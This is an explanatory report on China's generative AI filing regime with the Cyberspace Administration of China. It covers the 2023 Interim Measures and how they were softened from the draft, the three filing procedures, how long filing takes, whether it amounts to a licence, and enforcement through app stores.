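# China's generative AI filing regime and the pace of model releases

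## What is China's generative AI filing regime, and what does it cover?

China's generative AI filing regime, which dates from August 2023, applies to companies that offer chatbots, image generators or similar services to the public in mainland China. Before offering a service, a company must carry out a security assessment of it and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026), and a further 955 applications built on filed models had gone through a lighter procedure.

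The CAC, which now examines AI models, is above all a regulator of online content. The foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of one of the agency's earlier rules, dates the CAC's rise to a crackdown on social media in 2013. It also describes the risk of "destabilizing public opinion" as a key element in the Chinese government's idea of cybersecurity.

### The Interim Measures

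The regime rests on the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a regulation of 24 articles. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) circulated a stricter draft in April 2023 and adopted the revised text on 23 May, according to the CAC's official Chinese edition of the measures (2023). Six other bodies agreed to it, namely the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The heads of all seven agencies signed the measures on 10 July. The measures were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

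Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), judged in *Balance and Development* that this exclusion greatly lightened the compliance burden at the research stage. It also reassured companies that wanted generative AI only for internal use, such as making staff more efficient. A developer can therefore train a model of any capability, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the measures until it offers a service to the public there.

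Providers covered by the rules have duties much like a publisher's. Article 4 requires them to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. It also has provisions against discrimination and on intellectual property. Article 9 holds providers responsible, as producers, for whatever their service generates. Article 14 requires providers that find illegal output to stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities.

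The duties above apply to every provider in scope. Article 17 of the Interim Measures adds two more, but only for providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They must carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The article is a single sentence that sets no pass mark or deadline and does not require providers to wait for approval before launching.

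The test for who must file predates the measures and comes from rules issued in 2018. In DigiChina's translation, those rules define services with these properties as including listed types such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, livestreams, information sharing and mini-apps. They also include any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't fit easily into a list drawn from social media, but the second category is broad enough to cover it. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that in practice the filing generally applies to all public-facing generative AI, including chatbots and image generators.

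The 2018 rules also give an idea of what a "security assessment" originally meant. The company, or someone it hired, checked whether the company had enough content reviewers, verified users' real identities, kept logs of what users did, handled complaints and could assist the police. For a new service, the company had to submit the report before going online. The local internet regulator and the police then reviewed it on paper and carried out inspections where they saw a need, and neither the assessment nor the review involved questioning a model.

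On paper the penalties are mild. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, regulators first apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't apply, regulators can issue a warning, publish a criticism or order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Conduct that breaks other laws can still lead to police penalties or criminal prosecution. The measures set no fine of their own. The 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a large technology company, for failing to file if the company refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious.

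Losing access to users would cost far more, and app stores can help regulators cut off that access. Separate rules on synthetic media require app stores to check an app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*, by the Han Kun lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023), quotes the operator as saying that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China.

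### Three procedures with similar names

The word "filing" (*bei'an*) is confusing because Chinese regulators used it for an easier procedure, the algorithm registry, before they used it for generative AI. The CAC and three other agencies created the registry under rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a person sees next in a news or video app. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows those rules back to official alarm over Toutiao, a news app whose automated feed threatened the Communist Party's control over which stories reached readers. Regulators later added protections for delivery workers and limits on price discrimination, after public pressure.

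The recommendation rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Under Article 24 (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2022), a provider whose service meets the public-opinion test must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for publication "within 10 working days of providing services". If the documents are complete, the authorities must grant the filing within 30 working days. The service is already running by then, so the registry is a record of algorithms in use.

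A second regulation, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), brought generated content into the same registry when it took effect on 10 January 2023. Chinese technology companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and its definition covers most of what people now call generative AI, including question-and-answer dialogue. Both the companies that offer a service and the "technical supporters" behind them must file, and new products that meet the public-opinion test also need a security assessment. The registry included large models before the Interim Measures existed. In June 2023 the authorities published a list of 41 providers, including Baidu with a large-model algorithm named PLATO, as reported in Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic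 registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

Read literally, Article 17 only extends these older tools to a new kind of service. But their timing conflicts, since the algorithm filing comes after launch and the 2018 assessment comes before it. In practice, regulators resolved this by creating a new filing. Bit Wise concluded from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 that companies face a "dual registration system". The old algorithm registry remains, largely as a formality, alongside a much harder filing for generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this amounts to a licence.

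A third procedure, local registration, followed for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. For example, a company that builds a travel assistant on another firm's filed model registers the assistant with the local office of the CAC. The city government's *Guangzhou Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* lists the documents required for each procedure. The main advantage of registration for application developers is that they do not have to submit a security assessment report.

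| | Algorithm registry | Filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Algorithms in services that meet the public-opinion test | Generative AI services that meet the same test | Applications that call a filed model and meet the same test |
| Basis | Recommendation rules of 2022, extended by the deep-synthesis rules | Interim Measures, as regulators apply them | Interim Measures, as regulators apply them |
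| Main papers | Letter of commitment, account of security management, self-assessment, text for publication | Security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Similar papers, without the security assessment report |
| Decision | National or provincial office of the CAC | Provincial office, then the national CAC | Local office of the CAC |

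The older algorithm filing duties still apply alongside the newer procedures. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*, an overview by the Han Kun lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lists the duties of 2022 and 2023 among the rules in force, so a company with its own model and its own chatbot normally has to deal with both the algorithm registry and the generative AI filing. Once an application is online, it must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. In September and October 2026 alone, the CAC counted 133 new filings and 224 new local registrations.

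### Four acts that all go by the name of release

News reports use "releasing" a model to describe several different things a Chinese company may have done, and the filing requirements are not the same for all of them.

The rules plainly cover chatbots opened to the mainland public, whether through a website or an app. Running the model on the user's own device does not exempt a service from filing. The 133 services that completed the filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones.

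It is less clear whether the Interim Measures cover selling model access to businesses. Article 22 counts a company as a provider if it offers generative AI through an API (the connection by which one company's software calls another company's model). But Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public, and a bank that uses a model only among its own staff offers no such service. If the bank then puts the model into its customer app, it can use the lighter local registration only if the underlying model has a filing. This gives the developer a commercial reason to file even if it runs no chatbot itself. In practice, officials may also apply the rules to some products meant only for enterprise customers. Bit Wise cites industry insiders who said that officials read "public-facing" rather broadly. That evidence is anecdotal, and procedures differed from company to company and changed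 within months, according to the same study.

Publishing weights means posting a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. The Interim Measures do not mention weights. On an ordinary reading, a developer that only uploads weights does not have to file, because it is not providing generated content to the public, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in mainland China does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for services hosted inside the country, while open releases have continued. He adds that the government could certainly stop these releases, by legal means or otherwise.

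The measures also don't cover products launched abroad, because their users are not the mainland public. Bit Wise suggested that companies might launch a product overseas first while its filing was pending at home. But if a foreign service reaches users in mainland China and does not meet Chinese rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify other agencies to take "technical measures", which means blocking it.

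Since October 2026, trade controls separate from the filing regime have also applied to some model weights and some foreign launches. A different ministry administers them, with different forms and a different purpose. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), together with the science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. While the proposal is pending, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad or license them for use there. The proposed controls cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exclude access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson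 promised automatic permits for open-source releases and said the list would leave out technology that is already public.

### What would count as release restraint

A single model can thus have four release dates, and the filing may have affected only one of them, which matters for any claim that the regime holds Chinese AI back. Release restraint here means making a developer release later, or release less, than it otherwise would have. Neither the existence of a rule nor a long procedure is enough to show restraint. If a company files in March, receives its number in June and would not have had the product ready until July, the procedure added some paperwork but did not delay the release.

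Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the rule, so evidence of its effect has to be indirect. A finished product waiting for a filing number is good evidence of delay, especially if the company had announced an earlier date. A service that opens abroad months before it opens in China is suggestive, though the company may have wanted foreign revenue first. A company can also release less without releasing late, for instance by dropping a function or by selling only to businesses because releasing to the public is too much trouble. A chatbot that opens on the planned day but refuses to discuss Chinese leaders is a case of content control, because its developer has held nothing back from the market.

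Official figures are of little help here because the CAC lists only the services that succeed, not those still waiting. A model without a filing isn't necessarily waiting for one, either. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that the country had 305 large models and that only about 45% of them had a filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise pointed out that these institutions may never have intended to put their models online.

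## Why were the final 2023 rules softer than the draft?

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, and three months later the government published a much milder final version. Chinese scholars and companies had objected to the draft, and ministries with an interest in economic growth joined the CAC in issuing the final version. The changes mostly helped companies while they were developing their models, but the CAC gave up much less of its control over what chatbots could tell the public.

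### The April draft

The CAC issued the draft on its own and invited comments until 10 May. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the draft's 21 articles in English and Chinese. The most demanding articles required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to be able to guarantee the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. No developer could honestly promise either, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it wrong or one-sided, and they sometimes make things up. In a history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2025) call the standard "effectively impossible".

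Analysts disagree about how carefully officials had prepared the draft. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes it as "a makeshift effort" to assert control while companies rushed into the field. Kawashima's Japanese-language study, *The Balance between Regulation and Innovation in China's Generative AI Rules* (2025), finds signs of long preparation. The draft had detailed provisions on pre-training, fine-tuning and the human labelling of data, and it sharpened a duty, already in the 2022 rules on synthetic media, to manage training data.

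If officials wrote the draft in a hurry, some of the later softening only repaired poor drafting. If they worked on it for months, they meant to regulate how companies built their models and then largely gave that up. Kawashima's view is more persuasive because it rests on the details of the text, though a carefully prepared rule can still be unworkable.

### What changed by July

The table lists the main differences. The quoted phrases come from DigiChina's translation of the draft and China Law Translate's translation of the Interim Measures.

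| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use excluded (Art. 2) |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services that meet the public-opinion test; no timing given (Art. 17) |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
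| Training data | Provider answers for lawful sources and must "ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Lawful sources; "effective measures" to increase the same four qualities (Art. 7) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months through further training or similar methods (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for the correction (Art. 14) |
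| User identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| User data | No profiling based on what users type or how they use the service (Art. 11) | No ban on profiling; no collection of unnecessary personal data (Art. 11) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or end the service, for illegal activity only; keep records and report (Art. 14) |
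| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warning or correction, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warning or correction, then suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |

Replacing providers' duty to guarantee accuracy with a duty to take "effective measures" did the most to make the rules workable. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict liability towards a negligence standard. A single false answer could have put a provider in breach of the draft, but under the final text the provider can argue that it took reasonable care.

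The scope changed less than the English translation suggests. The Chinese sentence in the draft can also mean that the rules applied to companies that developed or used generative AI *and* served the public with it, and Kawashima translates it that way. The draft already contained the words "to the public", which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* called an important addition. The final rules added a sentence excluding research and internal use. Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows that the drafters also cut the words for research and development from the main clause. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, welcomed the exclusion and credited it to the public comments. The exclusion removed an uncertainty, because a company training a model for later release could have feared that the draft's duties applied from the first day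 of training.

The only estimate of how long the draft would have delayed Chinese companies concerns training data. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a draft requirement that all training data comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The newspaper reported that this would have set the companies back "by months" because they would have had to train new models without the wider internet. Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included sites with material that China censors, such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

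The newspaper doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, and the draft was less explicit than its account implies. The draft applied socialist values to generated content, while its article on training data demanded compliance with the Cybersecurity Law and other laws and let the CAC add further requirements. A strict regulator could have used those clauses to keep censored material out of training, so the delay of months is best understood as the delay that strict enforcement would have caused. The final text still restricts training data, since providers need lawful sources and people's consent, or another legal ground, to use their personal information.

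The draft's three-month deadline would have required providers to adjust their models outside the normal development cycle each time they learned of a forbidden answer, and to keep doing so for older versions, as both Asia Society and The China Project point out. The China Project thought the burden would fall hardest on open-source developers and could lead them to publish fewer models. The final text removed the deadline but added a duty to report illegal output to the authorities.

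Two other deletions made little difference. The draft's identity rule only repeated an obligation in the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and Kawashima cites a commentary that leaves open whether deleting the rule had any effect. The deleted fine was trivial, and the final rules kept the more serious penalty, suspension of the service.

The drafters conceded almost nothing on political content. They expanded the list of forbidden material to include harm to national security and to the nation's image, and they added a power to block foreign services. They did drop a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", and they tied the list to what existing laws prohibit, which Kawashima regards as a clarification.

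The final text also adds much new language about development. The state is to place "equal emphasis on development and security" and supervise the technology in a "tolerant and cautious" way. Other articles promote shared computing power and public training data, and require regulators to find methods compatible with innovation. A company could hardly sue over any of this, but Angela Zhang argues that such language carries weight because Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to legal texts for signs of what the leadership wants. On her account, the new articles signaled to officials that they should regulate AI companies lightly, and to investors that officials would do so.

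### Who pushed for the changes

Singer and Sheehan write that the draft met "unprecedented pushback" from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and the final text adopted many of them. Large technology companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. Singer and Sheehan single out Baidu, which had a product at stake because it had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March, a month before the draft appeared.

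The evidence for the lobbying is weaker than the evidence for the public debate. The news report that Singer and Sheehan cite for Baidu's role covers the launch of Ernie Bot and predates the draft. Other accounts make their claim plausible without confirming it. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage, though the article doesn't tie her remark to these rules. Baidu and Alibaba had kept in touch with regulators in the months before they launched their chatbots, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechNode (2023), so they had a way to raise objections.

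On 8 May, two days before the comment period closed, the state-run newspaper China Daily published some of the criticism in *Experts' take on AI service management*, three short commentaries by Liu, Chen and Kang (2023). Chen Zhi, a researcher on innovation policy, doubted that anyone could enforce the rule requiring consent to use personal information in training data, and reported industry worries that early and excessive rules would raise costs. Kang Tianxiong, a law professor, argued that providers should not have to review the legality of what their models generate, and hoped the final version would lower the industry's costs. The government met the general request for lower costs but kept the consent rule and the provider's responsibility as producer of the output.

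Pressure also came from inside the government. Singer and Sheehan emphasise that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed the final measures second, after the CAC, because signing order is one measure of an agency's influence in the Chinese system. That may read too much into the sequence, since the education ministry signed third, ahead of the science and industry ministries, and the State Council customarily lists these bodies in the same order. It is more significant that the economic and science agencies signed at all, after the CAC had issued the draft alone. Angela Zhang describes the NDRC and the science and industry ministries as counterweights to the CAC, and infers that the final text was a compromise after intense negotiations. The China Project likewise expected the science ministry to moderate the CAC's focus on security, but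 neither source cites a record of the talks.

The CAC adopted the measures only 13 days after the comment period closed. If the wording did not change between that adoption and the joint signing in July, any bargaining that led the CAC to accept the softer version was fast.

The weak economy helped the critics. Singer and Sheehan put China's growth in 2022 at 3.1 percent, among the lowest in four decades, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. ChatGPT had shown that American companies were ahead, and the US export controls of October 2022 threatened China's supply of advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan see the softening as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak.

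Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance, defended the new text in an article in the business magazine Caijing on 14 July, the day after the measures appeared. Its title included a phrase common in party circles, which Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The phrase is a reply to people who see each relaxation as a loss of security. If falling behind in AI is itself a danger to the country, then a rule that slows Chinese developers also harms security, and officials have to weigh that harm before they impose the rule. The argument does not settle how much control to give up, and supporters of strict censorship could accept it and still insist on every check before launch. Because the article came out after the decision, it is better evidence of how supporters justified the softer rules than of why the CAC softened them.

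### The reported licence

On 11 July, two days before the final text appeared, the Financial Times, citing two people close to Chinese regulators, reported that the CAC wanted companies to obtain a licence before releasing generative AI models. China Economic Review's *China drawing up tighter AI rules*, a summary of that report, presents this as a tightening of the April draft, which would have given companies 10 working days after launch to register a product. It quotes Matt Sheehan saying that the authorities were for the first time "having to do a trade-off" between leadership in AI and control of information.

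The comparison with the draft was only partly right. The 10-day period belongs to the older algorithm registry, whose procedures the draft borrowed. The draft also required a security assessment before launch, as Reuters reported the day the draft came out (Ye, 2023, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*).

The final text did not create a licence for generative AI. Article 17 requires only the assessment and the algorithm filing, and Article 23 requires providers to obtain a permit where another law or administrative regulation calls for one. The seven agencies had signed this text on 10 July, the day before the newspaper's report, so the report can't have led them to remove a licence clause. The unnamed sources may have been describing a plan that the CAC had already failed to get adopted, or how it meant to apply the assessment. Angela Zhang calls the assessment a licensing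 requirement, although the measures don't use the word.

### How much control the CAC gave up

The final rules relieved developers in at least two respects. They excluded research, which removed a whole stage of a company's work from their scope. They also dropped the requirement to guarantee that generated content was true. The CAC gave up more power with this second change than it might seem, because a rule that nobody can obey puts every company permanently in breach and lets the regulator choose whom to punish.

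For services open to the public, the softer wording left the CAC's discretion largely intact and in one place widened it. The draft tied the security assessment to the 2018 rules, which involved no model testing. The final text refers only to "relevant state provisions", which left officials free to introduce a harder test later. Article 7 similarly subjects training data to the "regulatory requirements" of the responsible departments, without listing them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, later wrote detailed requirements that Singer and Sheehan consider clearer for companies but "still highly burdensome". Even Angela Zhang, who makes the strongest case that the measures favoured growth, notes that they mostly restate existing law without defining anyone's rights, and that being interim makes them a weaker commitment.

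The changes between the April draft and the July rules may also make the concession look larger than it was, because Chinese regulators have started from strict drafts before and since. Angela Zhang recalls that the first draft of the E-Commerce Law, released in 2017, had eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies. In December 2025 the government published draft rules for companion chatbots, which according to The Star again required companies to train only on government-approved information. If officials expect to bargain, a strict first draft is partly an opening position and a poor guide to how much control they would insist on.

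## How does a service get through the filing, and is it a licence?

A Chinese company that has trained its own language model needs a filing number from the CAC before it can open a chatbot to the public in mainland China, but the Interim Measures do not describe how to get one. Outsiders have learned what they know of the procedure from local government guidance, lawyers, and consultants who sell help with it.

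### From the algorithm registry to the filing number

The company starts with the older algorithm registry. Under the Guangzhou guide, the authorities must check and accept the company's own details before it can enter its algorithm and the product that uses it. The public entry is short, but officials see much more. Sheehan found in the registry's user manual that companies must list the open-source and in-house datasets they trained on and declare whether their input data contain biometric or identity information. A company that sells one model in two ways may need two entries. According to Bit Wise, Baidu registered Ernie once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a "technical supporter", for its business products.

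For many algorithms the process ends there, but a public-facing chatbot goes on to the filing. In Guangzhou the company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form. Most companies have already talked to their provincial office by then. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System*, an online guide from an American consultancy that sells filing advice, calls this informal consultation universal practice, though no rule requires it, and estimates that it takes one to three months. A company can therefore be delayed before it formally applies, and the delay will not appear in any official record. A foreign company also needs a legal entity in mainland China as the applicant, because a representative office cannot file.

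The company then tests its service and writes up the results in a security assessment report. It submits this with its user agreement, privacy policy, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It must also describe the model's architecture, version, computing resources and outside components, and be able to show where the training data came from, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies with the filing. Companies that built on someone else's model may need its developer's help to provide this information. No single public checklist covers the whole country, so a company has to ask its province what it requires.

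Officials also receive accounts for testing the service. The Guangzhou guide requires two kinds, one with the service's additional moderation layer and one without it. The guide gives no reason, but the second kind lets a tester see what the model produces without filtering. A service that relies on a good keyword filter to block its model's bad output could pass a test of the finished product and still do poorly without the filter.

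The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model based on the office's feedback, then resubmits. Adjusting the model can mean fine-tuning it further, which is extra training to change how it answers. Bit Wise found that this could take several rounds before the CAC was satisfied. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify them. Neither the Guangzhou guide nor the Interim Measures limit the number of rounds or how long they may take, so applicants can lose the most time at this stage. Sabio describes applications that stall simply because the report mentions a safety control that is missing from the test version or doesn't work there.

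Once the provincial office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. Failure at this stage is more serious, because the Guangzhou guide requires the company to start the filing over instead of correcting the problem and resubmitting. If the service passes, the company receives its filing number.

Publication comes after approval, on a separate schedule. Provincial offices announce new filings on their WeChat accounts as they go, and the national CAC collects these announcements into a list. The first list, in April 2024, gave each model's name, company, location and number, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a legal news notice. It included Baidu and SenseTime, which had received approval the previous August. The listing date is therefore a poor guide to the approval date, and anyone who measures delays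 from the list will overstate them.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Tech Jacks Solutions gives the most specific estimates, at three to six months for the filing and two to three months for a local registration. A company with its own model would need four to nine months from its first conversation with officials to its filing number, including the informal consultation. Sabio writes only that a full filing can take several months and that there is no national deadline.

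Both firms earn money by guiding companies through the procedure, so they gain if clients expect it to be long and difficult. Neither says how many cases it has seen or how it reached its figures. The Tech Jacks guide also mentions a separate security assessment for services that reach 100 million users, but Article 17 of the Interim Measures contains no such threshold. The guide's estimates are best read as a rough indication that the process takes months, not weeks or years.

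The same guide puts the provincial office's initial review at 10 working days, so most of the three to six months must go on corrections, repeated tests and the national review. The guide estimates two to five months or more for the algorithm registry, well above the 30 working days that the 2022 rules allow. Both figures could be right, because the legal limit applies only to complete documents, and an official can keep a file incomplete by asking for another document.

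Neither firm puts a price on the work, but the guides show what a company has to pay for. This includes staff to prepare thousands of test questions, engineers to retrain the model between rounds, and someone to update a keyword list every week, even after the filing. Most of this work is needed even if a service has few users, so it is probably a bigger burden for a start-up than for Baidu or Alibaba. A start-up also has to keep paying its engineers while a finished product waits, which may cost more than the paperwork.

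### Registration or licence?

Chinese authorities keep registers of many things, from construction projects to the colour of each car. Sheehan explains that these registers are meant to give the government a record, and that officials explicitly distinguish them from licences. The name *bei'an* marks the generative AI filing as one of these registers, but two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy seem to disagree about what it had become by early 2024.

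Bit Wise quotes Zhang for the view that the filing is mere registration, but she regards the original requirement as a licence. She writes that officials relaxed it from late 2023, so that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. Sheehan, writing in February 2024, describes the opposite change. He says regulators inherited a registration procedure and turned it into something more like a licence, by withholding acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models".

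Bit Wise tried to settle the matter by checking official documents and Chinese legal commentary against interviews with lawyers who had taken AI companies through the filing. These interviews are a few months more recent than Zhang's, but the lawyers did not all agree. Some sources said companies started the process themselves, while others said it always began with a request from the CAC after the algorithm registration. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices forwarded documents to Beijing. Bit Wise suggested that practice might differ between provinces. According to the Guangzhou guide, companies there make the first approach and the provincial office does its own testing.

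The study supports Sheehan on the main point, since it found that officials test models before launch and can keep them offline. It isn't wholly independent of him, because he commented on a draft. The lawyers are also anonymous, and like the consultants they make a living because the procedure is difficult. But the Guangzhou guide comes from officials, who don't profit from that difficulty, and it describes the same sequence of tests, corrections and approval.

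The generative AI filing is a licence in the ordinary sense of the word, because even with complete papers a service cannot launch until officials are satisfied with how its model behaves. For the algorithm registry, by contrast, officials must accept any complete file. This difference matters more to the dispute than how strict the tests are.

Officials have no need to refuse an application they can send back as often as they like, so the filing could still be a licence even though no refusals have been published. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company can't really fail, since it adjusts its model and tries again if it doesn't pass. But Bit Wise thought that some companies might stay in this loop for a long time. For them the result is much the same as a refusal, except that they never receive a decision they could show to investors or challenge. The Guangzhou guide also provides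 for failure at the national stage, though the company may start again.

Zhang also argues that the requirement did little to delay the large companies. Eleven firms received approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The quick approvals are evidence of how heavy the burden was, but they don't show that the filing isn't a licence, since officials can grant licences quickly. She also cites lawyers at the firm Jingtian & Gongcheng who found the new assessment more stringent and time-consuming than the traditional assessment for online services.

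Zhang's interviewees may still have been describing a real process. Many companies build on another firm's filed model, and they now deal only with a local office. The match is imperfect, because the lawyers Zhang interviewed spoke of registering security assessments, and local registration requires no assessment report. They might instead have seen only the provincial stage of a longer process. Either way, their account does not fit companies that develop their own models, whose applications still went through testing in the spring of 2024. For those developers, the filing is in practice a licence to open a service to the public, but not a licence to train a model. "Registration" is a fair description of the process for an app that calls a filed model.

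### A lighter procedure for some, more detail for others

One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskier ones would go through the full procedure. It had relaxed its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024, partly because it could not keep up with those applications either. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models, reduce compliance costs for enterprises" and improve how its safety standards classify and grade systems.

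The clearest relief since then has come through local registration. It covered 105 applications by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. The number has since grown about ninefold. According to Sabio, an application can still register if it adds its own instructions to users' questions, and often if it lets the filed model look things up in a collection of documents. But a company that changes the model's weights, or runs a copy of an open model itself, generally needs the full filing.

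This sorts services by who controls the model rather than by risk. A companion chatbot with millions of users could in principle register locally if it called a filed model, while a small translation service that had fine-tuned its own copy of the same model would need the full filing. The CAC's approach has some logic, because its national office has already tested the model the chatbot calls but has never seen the translation service's version. Local registration is not automatic, though, and the app's provider remains responsible for its own content controls, user agreement and complaints system.

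There is less sign of relief for companies with their own models. In 2025 the requirements for the security assessment became a national standard, which Sabio treats as the current baseline for filings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, notes in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that the final text is much more detailed than an earlier draft, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data. More detail can help applicants who previously had to guess what officials wanted, but it also adds to their work. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zhuang kept his promise for these companies, because there are no reliable figures for how long filings took in 2024.

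Going without a filing has become riskier. Sabio reports that in 2026 the CAC targeted missing filings and registrations as part of a national campaign against irregular AI applications. A company may have to explain itself to regulators, correct the problem or suspend the AI function, and it may lose its website or its place in the app stores.

### Does a new version have to file again?

Chinese developers often release new versions of their models, so the rule for updates matters almost as much as the rule for the first launch. If every version needed its own filing, a company on the three-to-six-month timetable could spend much of the year waiting.

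No published rule appears to require a new filing for every new version of a model. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to carry out formalities for "the filing, modification, or canceling of filings", which implies that a company can amend an existing filing. Sabio says that, after approval, a provider must reassess the model after a material update and, separately, complete a change procedure when the information in the filing changes. That information includes the version, so even a modest upgrade could require the change procedure. Tech Jacks Solutions writes that material changes to the architecture, the sources of training data or the scope of the service "may require a new filing or amendment".

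Neither guide defines "material", so the company must first judge for itself what counts. Officials may later disagree, since the CAC can carry out spot checks without notice. The guides leave room for a strange outcome in which a developer can replace its whole model under an old number, provided it reassesses the new model and updates its filing, while another company that slightly fine-tuned the same model has to file from the beginning.

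The official lists do not show whether officials test a company's later models. Sabio reproduces 16 names from the lists, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and none has a version number. DeepSeek's entry shows that it has a filing, but not which of its models officials tested. CSET's translators doubted that the authorities could enforce the stricter parts of the national standard at a time of fierce competition and "rapid model iteration". Reassessment after updates looks like one of the harder duties to enforce, because it depends on companies reporting their own changes.

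### Enforcement through the app stores

App stores make it difficult for a company to skip the filing and still reach users through a phone app. Apple removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, and Zhang writes that it had been ordered to do so. The notice to developers that Xie and Zhao reproduce relied on the deep-synthesis rules and mentioned a permit from the industry ministry, but did not mention a generative AI filing.

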